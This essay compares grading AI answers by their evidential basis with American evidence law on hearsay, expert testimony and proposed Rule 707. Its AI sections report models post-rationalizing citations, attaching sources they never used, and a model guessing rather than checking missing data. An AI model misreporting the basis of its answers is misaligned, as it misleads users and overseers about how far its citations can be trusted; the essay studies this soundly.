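# Judging AI answers by their evidential basis rather than their correctness

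## What separates a correct answer from a well-based one?

The basis of an answer is whatever actually produced it, which might be a document, a memorized pattern or a guess. A true answer can have a poor basis, as when a student who has not done the reading guesses correctly on an exam. A false answer can also have a respectable basis, as when someone relies on a misprint in a good encyclopedia. Institutions differ over how much the basis matters. An exam marker gives full credit for a lucky guess, while a court may refuse to hear an ordinary witness who lacks "personal knowledge", meaning that they did not perceive the event themselves, however accurate their account. Testers of artificial intelligence have mostly acted like exam markers, grading answers as right or wrong regardless of where they came from.

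### Answers from memory and answers from documents

The AI systems discussed here are language models, programs that take in text and produce more text, roughly a word at a time. Engineers do not write facts into them by hand. A model is a network of simple units in layers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts the strength of the connections between those units when the model makes mistakes. These connection strengths are called weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an immense quantity of text. In later stages, developers reward the outputs they want and penalize the ones they do not. When the finished model answers a question about Germany or drug doses without looking anything up, it draws on its weights. Researchers call the information stored there parametric memory, because weights are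 also known as parameters.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of a model answering from parametric memory. Researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude, which had nothing to consult, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered Austin. Inside the network, they found activity that represented Dallas being in Texas, and then activity that represented Austin being the capital of Texas. When they swapped the Texas pattern for a California one, the answer changed to Sacramento. This change shows that the model was using the information about the state, whereas finding "Texas" inside the network would show only that the information was present.

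This kind of memory is more reliable for some facts than for others. A country's capital appears often in the training text, and models rarely get it wrong. A stranger's birthday may appear once or never, and it can't be predicted from other birthdays. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in a simplified mathematical setting that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives, even if the training text contains no errors. Researchers call such confident falsehoods hallucinations, and their wording doesn't reveal that they are false.

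A model's memory also goes out of date, and retraining the model to correct it is expensive. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) describes as a coupling of two parts. A retriever searches a collection for passages relevant to the question, and a generator, usually a language model, uses those passages to answer it. The generator often adds citations, which are markers after a claim that point to a particular passage, so that a user can check the claim.

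Retrieval gives a model passages to draw on, but the model still has what it learned in training, and nothing forces it to use the passages instead. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models often ignore the text they are given because it can conflict with what they learned in training, and that researchers still poorly understand when and how this happens. An answer from a RAG system therefore has at least two possible sources, the retrieved passages and the model's training, and a citation points only to the passages.

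### Grading by outcome

Outcome scoring grades an answer only by whether it is correct. It is easy to do and requires only an answer key, not a theory of how the model works. Kalai and colleagues surveyed popular benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models, and found that the vast majority use outcome scoring, usually counting "I don't know" as wrong.

Grading on accuracy alone rewards guessing. If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing is the better strategy whenever *p* is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a birthday, where a random guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. The same page compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost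 every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini therefore has the higher accuracy, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

One solution is to penalize wrong answers. If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and abstaining scores 0, then a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust to it. This would probably discourage much guessing, but it still scores only outcomes. A model that guesses correctly against the odds gets the same full point as a model that read the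 answer in a reliable source.

### Three tests of one answer

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Someone asks a RAG system for the capital of Germany, and the model has two documents to draw on. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin." Document 2 mentions only that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and attaches a citation.

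We check whether an answer is true by comparing it with the facts, or with an answer key that someone has already checked against the facts. The answer "Berlin" passes this test, which does not involve the documents.

Whether a cited source supports a claim depends only on the two texts, so one can check it without knowing anything about the model. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a handy test from earlier work, which puts "According to" and the name of the source in front of the claim and asks whether the result is acceptable. "According to document 1, the capital of Germany is Berlin" is acceptable. The same sentence with document 2 is not, because document 2 is about Berlin's nightlife, which doesn't establish that the city is the capital.

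*Did the model use the source?* A model used a source if the source influenced its answer, so that changing the source would tend to change the answer. Suppose someone edits document 1 to give the capital as Hamburg and asks again. If the model now answers Hamburg, it was drawing on the document. If it still answers Berlin, the answer probably came from its weights. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) bases its measurements on edits of this kind. The answer won't always change, because a model that used document 1 the first time might fall back on memory once the document contains something absurd. Wallat and colleagues allow for this by saying that altering the relevant information should change either the answer or the way the model arrives at it.

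The last two tests are easy to confuse, partly because researchers use inconsistent terms for them. Van Dort and Heuss phrase them as two questions, "Could this source support the claim?" and "Did this source cause the claim?" Worledge and colleagues call a source that supports an output corroborative and a source that helped produce it contributive, though by contributive they mainly mean documents in the training data. Some researchers use "answer faithfulness" to mean only support. Wallat and colleagues require both support and causation for citation faithfulness. The system must have retrieved the cited document, and the document must support the statement and have causally influenced it.

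A model can arrive at the answer "Berlin" in several ways. In the good case, it takes the fact from document 1 and cites that document. In another, it produces "Berlin" from its weights without using the documents, then cites document 1 because it agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The citation is correct because the document supports the claim, but it is not faithful because the model didn't get the answer from the document. Post-rationalization can also produce a visibly wrong citation. If the model cites document 2 merely because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation doesn't support the answer, even though the answer is true.

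A lucky guess is another case, though it is not part of the original example. Suppose the retriever finds nothing useful and the weights hold no reliable information about German government. The model names the largest German city it can produce, Berlin, and cites nothing. The answer is right, but the same method wrongly gives Istanbul for Turkey and Toronto for Canada.

| How the model arrives at "Berlin" | Document cited | True? | Does the source support it? | Did the model use the source? |
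|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes it from document 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recalls it, then attaches a document that agrees | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recalls it, then attaches a document that mentions Berlin | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Guesses the largest city | None | Yes | No source to test | No source to test |

Outcome scoring gives all four rows the same mark. An answer can also pass the later tests and fail the first. If the retriever had returned an old West German handbook that gives the capital as Bonn, a model could take Bonn from it and cite it, and the citation would be perfectly faithful even though the answer is now false. A model can also use a document that doesn't support its answer. The nightlife document, for example, might be enough to make a model answer Berlin even though it doesn't say that Berlin is the capital.

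The first two rows contain identical text: the same sentence about Berlin, followed by the same pointer to document 1. A reader who opens document 1 finds the fact there in both cases. The difference lies in how the model produced the text, and detecting it requires rerunning the model with altered documents or looking inside it. Cases like the second row occur in practice. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) estimates that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia.

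### When the difference could matter

When a model names Berlin as Germany's capital from memory and then cites a document that supports the answer, the reader may be no worse off. The answer is right, and anyone who opens the document will find real evidence for it. Memory is even a decent basis here, since models rarely get capitals wrong. The fault is that the citation implies the model got the answer from the document. Wallat and colleagues hold that a model answering from memory should cite itself or omit the citation. A lucky guess without a citation doesn't misreport its basis, but that basis is poor.

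A model that misreports the basis of its answers can start giving wrong ones when the facts change. van Dort and Heuss give the case of a medical system that recalls an answer about drug interactions from its training and attaches a document that happens to confirm it. If the advice later changes and the hospital replaces the document, a model that had been reading the document will give the new advice, but one that had been answering from memory may well repeat the old advice and cite the new document for it. Before the change, comparing the models' answers with each other or with the document would not have distinguished the two models.

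*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model guessed when it could have looked up the missing information. The model, Qwen3-32B, was given a small table with one field marked as not supplied. It was told that missing meant unknown and that it could look the field up with a single tool call. Each puzzle had two versions that looked the same to the model, but the missing value made a given answer right in one and wrong in the other. In 21 of 64 cases where the field mattered, the model skipped the call and gave a definite answer. Eleven of those answers were right and ten were wrong. The near-even split comes from the design, so it doesn't show how often guesses succeed in ordinary use. A second model in a related experiment made no such unsupported claim in 512 responses. Scoring by correctness would have passed the eleven right answers, even though they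 had the same basis as the ten wrong ones.

Bronder also found the guesses without an answer key, using a program that tried every permissible value in the missing field. If different values led to different correct answers, the visible evidence could not have settled the matter. The program flagged all 21 answers and requested the missing evidence. With it, the ten wrong answers became right, and the eleven right answers stayed the same but now had evidence behind them. This method works because the tables are small and the rules are explicit. It would not work for a legal brief, because nobody can list every permissible value of what the brief leaves out.

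Philosophers call accidental success epistemic luck. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the term to AI systems that act correctly while giving a faulty explanation, and warns against relying on systems whose successes are systematically lucky. The warning matters most where nobody can check each success. Wallat and colleagues observe that documents in law and medicine are complex enough that even checking a claim against its source can take a specialist. Van Dort and Heuss add that the people who depend most on AI for information are often the least able to assess the documents behind it. A citation is more likely to discourage these people from checking than to prompt them to check.

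An overseer, meaning anyone who has to decide whether to rely on a system's answers or train it on them, could use basis scoring, which grades an answer by what produced it, either in addition to its correctness or instead of it. This takes more work than consulting an answer key, and it is especially hard to observe whether the model used a source. If an answer is known to be correct, when should an overseer still care whether the source supports it and whether the model used that source? And if nobody can check whether the answer is correct, how far can checking support and use substitute for that?

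## When do courts exclude testimony because of its source?

Courts have to settle disputed facts without being able to look up the answers. If a driver hits a cyclist and speeds off, the court has to rely largely on what people say to determine the color of the car. American law has detailed rules about how those people must have learned what they say. In federal courts, these are the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) gives their official text as of December 2024.

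A judge ruling on whether to admit testimony usually doesn't know whether it is true, and isn't supposed to decide that. An eyewitness needs to show very little to be allowed to testify, and the jury weighs most doubts about her.

### What the judge decides

In a jury trial, the judge decides whether the jurors may hear a piece of evidence (its admissibility), and the jurors decide how far to believe it (its weight). Relevant evidence is admissible unless another rule excludes it. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even a little more or less probable. A judge who excludes relevant testimony because of its source is therefore keeping out something that bears on the case. Rule 403 separately lets a judge exclude relevant evidence from any source if it would do much more harm than good, for instance by inflaming the jury.

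Rulings on admissibility often depend on a preliminary fact, such as whether the witness was at the scene. Under Rule 104(a) the judge decides most of these facts, and the Supreme Court held in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) that the standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. For a few preliminary facts, the rules require only evidence "sufficient to support a finding". The judge then asks whether reasonable jurors could find the fact more likely than not, even if the judge would not. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the witness saw the car. The judge would exclude the testimony under the preponderance standard, but would admit it under the lower one if reasonable jurors could find that the witness probably saw the car.

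Under both standards, the judge rules on how the witness formed her belief and doesn't need to decide what color the car was. The advisory committee that drafted the rules assumed this. In its notes to the U.S. Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), it quotes a scholar who called it "altogether atypical, extraordinary" for a judge to exclude evidence because the judge doesn't believe it.

### One witness and a red car

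If the cyclist's lawyer calls a witness to say that the car was red, whether the jury hears her testimony depends on how she knows.

If she saw the car, the U.S. Code's *Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge* lets her testify as long as there is evidence on which a jury could find that she perceived it. This is the lower standard, and she can meet it with her word alone, by saying that she stood at the crossing and watched the car go past. The drafters add that personal knowledge "is not an absolute" and can consist of what a witness thinks she knows from perception. She may therefore testify even if it was dusk, she had left her glasses at home and she can say only that she thinks the car was red. Rule 104(e) protects the right of the driver's lawyer to raise these points, but they affect only how much weight the jury gives her testimony. The judge would stop her only if no reasonable juror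 could believe that she saw the car, for example because she admits that she was in another city.

If she was instead indoors and a neighbor told her the color, Rule 602 bars her from testifying that the car was red, because she didn't perceive the car. The rule doesn't bar her from testifying that the neighbor said it was red, because she heard the neighbor say so. But that testimony may be hearsay. Under Rule 801, hearsay is a statement that someone made outside the trial and that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts, and Rule 802 excludes it unless an exception applies. The neighbor's remark is hearsay if the lawyer offers it to show that the car was red, but not if the lawyer offers it only to explain why the witness told the police to look for a red car, since then it matters only that the neighbor said it. The drafters cite a case in which General Motors offered customers'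 letters of complaint to show why it had canceled a dealer's franchise. For that purpose, it didn't matter whether the complaints were justified.

These rules can't stop a witness from claiming she saw something she only heard about. Her own word is enough to establish personal knowledge, so she can get her testimony admitted by saying she saw the car. This resembles post-rationalization by a language model, since her words are the same as an honest eyewitness's and it takes further questioning to find out where they came from.

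### Exceptions to the hearsay rule

The hearsay rule has many exceptions. Those in Rule 803 apply whether or not the original speaker could come to court, while those in Rule 804 apply only if the speaker is unavailable, for example because they have died. In each case the circumstances are supposed to make up for the speaker's absence.

| Statement made outside court | Rule | Why a court may admit it |
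|---|---|---|
| A bystander shouts that a red car has hit someone, as the car drives off | 803(1) and (2) | The speaker had little time to forget or invent |
| A garage's repair log lists a red car with a broken headlight | 803(6) | Staff with knowledge make such records routinely, and the business depends on them |
| A witness described the car at an earlier trial and has since died | 804(b)(1) | The opponent had the chance and the motive to cross-examine |
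| The cyclist, believing that she is about to die, describes the car | 804(b)(2) | People near death supposedly have little reason to lie |
| A friend who has left the country admitted lending his red car to a driver he knew was drunk | 804(b)(3) | People seldom say such damaging things about themselves unless they believe them |

According to the drafters' notes, the absent speaker must have had first-hand knowledge even under these exceptions. A bystander who repeated someone else's shout wouldn't qualify. Rule 805 requires a separate exception for each link in a chain of statements, as when the garage's log records what a customer said about the car. Rule 806 lets the other side attack the absent speaker's credibility as if he had testified. Rule 807 is a catch-all for hearsay that fits no listed exception. The statement must have sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness and be better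 evidence on the point than anything else the party could reasonably obtain. A judge applying Rule 807 comes close to assessing whether a particular statement is reliable, which the other rules mostly avoid.

Courts can admit an opposing party's statement without a hearsay exception, even if the speaker had no first-hand knowledge. Suppose the car turns out to be a delivery company's van, and the company's owner told the witness, "Our red van hit that cyclist." The owner was at her desk at the time and knew this only from an employee's phone call. The cyclist can still use the statement against the company. Rule 801(d)(2) classes an opposing party's statement as not hearsay, and the drafters approve of its traditional exemption from the first-hand knowledge requirement. They also require no guarantee of trustworthiness, explaining that such statements are admitted as a result of the adversary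 system. It would be hard to explain why courts admit this second-hand report if they excluded others simply for being unreliable.

### Inferences and experts

The witness might also have inferred the car's color. Say she came outside after the crash and saw a red scrape on the bicycle's white frame. The U.S. Code's *Rule 701. Opinion Testimony by Lay Witnesses* allows an ordinary witness to give an opinion if it is rationally based on what she perceived, helps the jury and doesn't depend on specialized knowledge. She can say that the scrape looked like red paint. A judge might let her add that a red car seemed to have made it, though another judge might leave that step to the jury. Ordinary witnesses often give opinions of this kind, such as how fast a car was going or how dark it was, because such things are hard to describe without drawing inferences. If she had seen nothing and only thought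 that the driver seemed the type to own a red car, the judge would exclude her opinion even if it was right.

Courts separate ordinary opinions from expert ones by the reasoning behind them. In an example the drafters borrow from a Tennessee case, an ordinary witness with the right experience may say that a substance looked like blood, but only an expert may say that bruising around the eyes indicates a skull injury. Experience also affects what a witness may identify. In *United States v. Westbrook* (1990), a federal appeals court approved testimony from two heavy amphetamine users that a substance was amphetamine. It held that the trial judge should have excluded a third witness's testimony, even though she made the same identification, because she had no experience with the drug.

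Rule 602 doesn't apply to expert testimony from a chemist who never saw the car but has analyzed paint from the bicycle, because Rule 703 lets experts base opinions on facts they did not perceive. She may even rely on inadmissible hearsay, such as a colleague's lab report, if other experts in her field would reasonably rely on that kind of information. Rule 703 strictly limits how much of the report she can reveal to the jury, so the report can support her opinion without being admitted as evidence itself.

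The chemist needs a sound method in place of personal knowledge. Rule 702 requires that her testimony rest on sufficient facts or data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for checking this and told them to look at an expert's methods rather than her conclusions. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), it conceded that methods and conclusions are not entirely distinct, since a judge may find too wide a gap between an expert's data and her opinion. A judge who thinks the conclusion absurd may therefore look harder at the method, but still needs to find a fault in how the expert reached that conclusion.

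The standard of proof is also higher for the chemist than for the passerby. Rule 702 has stated since 2023 that the party offering expert testimony must show that it more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that many courts had been treating those requirements as questions about the testimony's weight and leaving them to the jury. The stricter standard makes some sense, because jurors know from their own lives how well people see at dusk, but few can tell a good paint analysis from a bad one.

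The Sixth Amendment also gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), an expert had told the jury about an absent analyst's findings while explaining his own opinion of a drug test. The Supreme Court held that this violates the defendant's right if the analyst's statements are "testimonial", which roughly means that the analyst made them for use as evidence. Lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on such statements without disclosing them, but Furman reports that most seem to think the expert may not. If they are right, experts for the prosecution have much less freedom than Rule 703 appears to give them.

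### The proposal to change Rule 104

In August 2026 the Judicial Conference, the policymaking body of the federal courts, published a proposal to rewrite the rule on preliminary facts. Its *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026) would write the more-likely-than-not standard into Rule 104(a) as the default and remove from Rule 104(b) the concept of "conditional relevance", the idea that some evidence matters only if a further fact is true. Berman's *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead* (2026) quotes the drafters' original 1972 example of a letter supposedly from Y, which can't prove that Y admitted something unless Y wrote or authorized it. The present committee, which is also studying a Rule 707 for evidence produced by AI, thinks that nearly all evidence depends on further facts in this way, and that a special category for some of it only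 causes confusion.

The change affects eyewitnesses because the drafters of Rule 602 described it as a special application of Rule 104(b). The witness's account of the car is useful only if she saw it. The proposal would remove the category but keep the low threshold. The committee lists Rule 602 among the rules for which a lower standard is appropriate, because jurors are ordinarily as well placed as the judge to decide the point and unlikely to be misled. The public can comment until February 15, 2027, according to the U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026). The change could take effect in December 2028 at the earliest.

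### The reasons for caring about the source

The drafters of Rule 602 trace it to the common law's insistence on "the most reliable sources of information." Someone who saw the car is usually a better source than someone who heard about it, since every retelling is another chance for error. But reliability can't be the whole explanation. A calm neighbor at the curb may have had a much better view than a frightened witness across the street, yet if the neighbor doesn't come to court, the jury may hear the frightened witness and nothing from the neighbor. The drafters describe three ideal conditions for testimony (an oath, the presence of the jury and cross-examination by the other side) and concede that much evidence not given under these conditions "may be inherently superior to much that is."

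Of the three conditions, they emphasize cross-examination the most. It tests the witness's perception, her memory and how she words her account. The Advisory Committee on Evidence's *Preliminary Note on Hearsay* divides these into questions, such as whether the witness perceived the event and whether she constructed her memory of it afterwards. The legal textbook section *§ 31.02 Rationale for Hearsay Rule* applies them to a witness who says she saw the accused shoot the victim. She may have had only a split second to look, or been far away. She may have since absorbed another witness's account, or she may be lying.

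In the case of the red car, the driver's lawyer can ask the witness whether the street lights were on, whether she had seen a photograph of a red car before she spoke to the police, and whether she would call maroon red. If she is only repeating her neighbor's words, she can't answer these questions for the neighbor. The jurors would then have very little basis for judging the statement, even though it may well be true.

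This rationale accounts for some rules that reliability alone does not. For example, a party's own statements can be used against it because it doesn't need a chance to cross-examine itself. The rationale also applies when a witness changes her story. Suppose she told a police officer that the car was red and then testifies that it was blue. Under the rules Congress enacted in 1975, the jury could treat the earlier statement as proof of the color only if she had made it under penalty of perjury, in a formal proceeding or a deposition. Otherwise, the jury could use it only as a reason to doubt her testimony.

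In April, the Supreme Court (2026) ordered that restriction removed, effective December 1, 2026. The original drafters had wanted no such restriction, because the witness is in court and the other side can question her about both versions of her account. Congress had added it partly to avoid disputes over whether she ever made the earlier statement. In papers published by U.S. Courts, the committee that proposed the change replies that an unrecorded statement is no harder to prove than any other unrecorded fact.

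This reasoning depends on how well cross-examination works. The original drafters wrote of the "belief, or perhaps hope" that it exposes mistakes, but they offered no measurements. They also recorded complaints that the hearsay rules are bulky and do a poor job of separating good hearsay from bad. They rejected letting judges weigh each statement on its merits because it would give judges too much discretion and make rulings harder to predict. American courts therefore mostly sort hearsay by type, so they can admit a bystander's mistaken shout while excluding a careful account that the same bystander gave the next morning.

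### A system that excludes less

The drafters also considered abolishing the hearsay rule, and noted that an English act of 1938 had gone some way toward this in civil cases. Section 1 of the Civil Evidence Act 1995 went further, barring English civil courts from excluding evidence because it is hearsay. A party that plans to use hearsay should give notice, and the other side can ask for permission to call the original speaker and cross-examine her. Section 4 lists factors the court may consider when weighing the statement, including whether the party could reasonably have brought the speaker to court, whether she spoke at the time of the events, whether the statement passed through several people and whether anyone involved had a motive to mislead.

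In an English civil court, the witness could report that her neighbor said the car was red. The judge, who usually sits without a jury in civil cases, might give this little weight if the neighbor lived around the corner but had not been called to testify. If the neighbor had since died but had written the color down within minutes of the crash, the judge might rely on it heavily. English judges consider many of the same factors about a statement's source that matter under the American rules, but they use them to decide how much the statement counts rather than whether to hear it. Weighing a statement this way is closer to basis scoring than excluding it is. It is also easier without a jury, since a judge sitting alone has often heard the evidence by the time anyone objects to it.

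The American drafters were not persuaded. They wanted some specific assurance of credibility before admitting the words of a speaker who could not come to court. They also expected the Sixth Amendment to keep much hearsay out of criminal trials whatever the rules said, and they did not want separate laws of evidence for civil and criminal cases. England has accepted separate rules, and its criminal courts still exclude hearsay unless a recognized ground for admitting it applies, the parties agree to admit it, or the judge finds that doing so is in the interests of justice.

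## How do courts treat answers produced by a machine?

Suppose nobody saw the car that hit a cyclist, but a shop's security camera filmed it in black and white. A police clerk uploads the clip to an AI program that estimates a car's color from its model and shade of gray, and the program outputs "red". The cyclist's lawyer wants the jury to hear this. The Federal Rules of Evidence have tests for witnesses who perceived an event and for experts who can explain a method, but the program did not see the crash and cannot testify.

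A lawyer could type questions to a chatbot, as a New York court did in *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over the running of a trust. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, discusses the case in the papers for its May meeting. An expert had checked his damages figures with Microsoft Copilot, but he couldn't recall what he had typed or say which sources Copilot had used. The court tried Copilot itself and got a different figure each time it entered the same prompt. When it asked whether the calculations were reliable enough for court, Copilot replied that experts should verify them. The court learned something about Copilot this way, but this was not cross-examination, because Copilot was not under oath and nothing it wrote could show what had produced the expert's figure.

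An AI program has more in common with an expert, because it applies a method to data to reach a conclusion that jurors could not easily reach themselves. It also resembles an instrument such as a thermometer, which gives a reading without anyone vouching for it. But a thermometer measures one quantity, and anyone who doubts it can check it against a second one. The clerk's program infers the color from patterns in its training data, and it might do well on sedans in daylight but badly on vans under street lights.

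| Source | What its accuracy depends on | How the other side can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Eyewitness | Perception, memory and honesty | Cross-examine her |
| Expert | Her data, her method and how she applied it | Cross-examine her and criticize the method |
| Thermometer | Construction and calibration | Compare it with another thermometer |
| AI program | Its training data, the input and how it processes them | Rerun it, try it on known cases, or question someone who understands it |

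### The witness who pressed the button

Little in the current rules would clearly stop the clerk from telling the jury what appeared on her screen. She saw the screen, so she has the personal knowledge that Rule 602 requires. The hearsay rule covers statements by people, not a program's output. Rule 702 governs expert opinions, and she offers no opinion of her own. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee, describes such a witness as someone who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works.

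The lawyer might not need the clerk, since Rule 902(13) lets a party authenticate a computer's output with a certificate. The standard of proof for authenticity is low, and a certificate doesn't establish that the output is reliable. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

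If the lawyer had instead called an imaging expert who used the same program, the judge would have examined the program's reliability under Rule 702. Courts seem to handle such cases reasonably well. The committee's papers describe *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), in which a federal court in Delaware excluded a damages expert's testimony, partly because he couldn't explain how a software tool had scored the patents at issue. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), an engineer had finished his report on a defective splitting maul and then asked ChatGPT to confirm his conclusions. The court let him testify because his opinion came from decades of experience and his own analysis. Since ChatGPT had not produced the opinion, the court treated its unreliability as largely irrelevant.

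It's less clear how often AI output reaches a jury without an expert. According to the minutes attached to Furman's report, the Justice Department told the committee that this was not yet a problem in court. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished a program that copies the contents of a phone, which may need no expert, from an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or infers relationships between people.

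The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, points to a case involving a facial recognition match. The database consisted largely of people of color who had been ticketed for traffic violations, and the officers had no training in the software. But the court decided only that a lawsuit against the police department could go ahead, not whether a jury could hear about the match. The documented problem in courtrooms is therefore small so far, although defendants are unlikely to challenge a conclusion if they don't know a program produced it.

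### Proposed Rule 707

In May 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended publishing a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The draft appeared that August in the Judicial Conference of the United States' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025), with comments due by February 16, 2026. It covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, but exempted "simple scientific instruments". The machine's output would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements if Rule 702 would have applied to the same conclusion from a witness. The committee had considered amending Rule 702 itself, but that rule had just changed in 2023, and a passage on machines would have fit poorly in a rule about experts in general.

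The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. According to Furman's minutes, three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought the rule was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) observed that the term machine-generated evidence, taken literally, covers a computer printout. Other commenters found the exemption for simple instruments vague or thought the whole rule premature.

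The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the proposed rule would probably backfire by encouraging parties to offer unreliable evidence. Parties could read a rule on how to admit AI output without an expert as an invitation to do so. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has advised the committee, disagreed, replying that "the status quo already allows this," according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She seems right about the law, though a new rule could still draw lawyers' attention to an option they had overlooked.

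On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to proceed with the published draft. It considered three redrafts. One would always require an expert to establish reliability, another would also require an expert at trial, and a third would "ordinarily" require one. Members preferred the third but wanted to hear from technical experts and practicing lawyers before publishing it.

Under that redraft, the cyclist's lawyer would have to show four things about the answer "red":

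1. It will help the jury.
2. It is based on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. It reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to this case.

For the last three, she would normally need an expert to explain how the program reliably produced the answer. In exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. She would also have to give the driver's lawyer reasonable notice. The redraft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence and drops the exemption for instruments. It doesn't apply to facts a judge can accept without proof, such as Capra's example of distances on Google Maps.

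The redraft's explanatory note lists what a judge should examine. For the clerk's program, this would include whether the training data contained enough footage like the shop's, whether anyone had tested the program in similar conditions, whether the answer could be reproduced, and whether evaluators independent of the developer had access to the program. The jury might still see the answer without hearing from an expert, because the lawyer could use an expert just to satisfy the judge beforehand. The note addresses this problem by suggesting a warning to jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

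The symposium took place at the committee's meeting in Boston on October 15, 2026. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes its purpose as deciding whether the committee needed Rule 707 or a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. Deepfakes raise a different problem, since a party offers a fabricated recording as genuine, whereas everyone knows that the answer "red" came from a program. They still took up much of the attention. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, where a policy counsel from OpenAI said she did not expect any scientific method to detect AI images in future.

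At the end of 2026, Rule 707 was not in force, and the amendments published for comment that August did not include it. Furman told the committee in May that a rule published that summer could not take effect until December 2028, so if the committee publishes Rule 707 in 2027, it would probably not take effect until December 2029. Courts elsewhere are also drafting rules. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that the text of Ontario's civil rules was due in November.

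### Explaining the method or testing it

The redraft leaves judges with the hard question of whether to admit evidence from programs that nobody can fully explain. In *Machines Like Me* (2024), which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules excerpts in its May papers, Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito argue that courts should exclude it. Under *Daubert*, judges must examine an expert's method, but a judge who can't trace how a network reached a match is accepting the result without examining the method. They describe an image system that seemed to have learned to identify horses but was detecting a copyright tag that appeared only in the horse pictures.

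Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney are more permissive in *Generative AI as Courtroom Evidence* (2025), also excerpted there, and would accept good independent testing in place of an explanation. They borrow a question from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather trust an untried aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has completed 100 flights safely but has no such explanation. Daubert lists testing and error rates among the factors a judge should consider. Feigenson and Carney add that developers regularly test their own models, but independent tests of AI used in the justice system are few and have given mixed results.

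The committee's note takes a middle position. If nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually exclude the output, but an expert can overcome this by describing how the system was trained and showing, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors. The horse detector, however, would have passed any test that used pictures from the same collection, with their tags, and then failed on an untagged picture of a horse. A judge relying on test results therefore needs to know whether the tests would have exposed a bad method, which is presumably why the note calls for validation in circumstances similar to the case.

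### Other ways to close the gap

Capra's main argument for applying the tests for expert testimony to AI output is consistency. Judges already demand proof that an AI tool is reliable when an expert uses it, and it would be odd to demand less when no expert appears. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* endorses the rule on the similar ground that AI output often functions like expert testimony. Some lawyers wanted separate standards for machines. One objection, in testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published for its January 15 hearing, is that judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit algorithms. Capra answers that separate standards would subject the same program to one test when an expert relied on it and another when no expert did.

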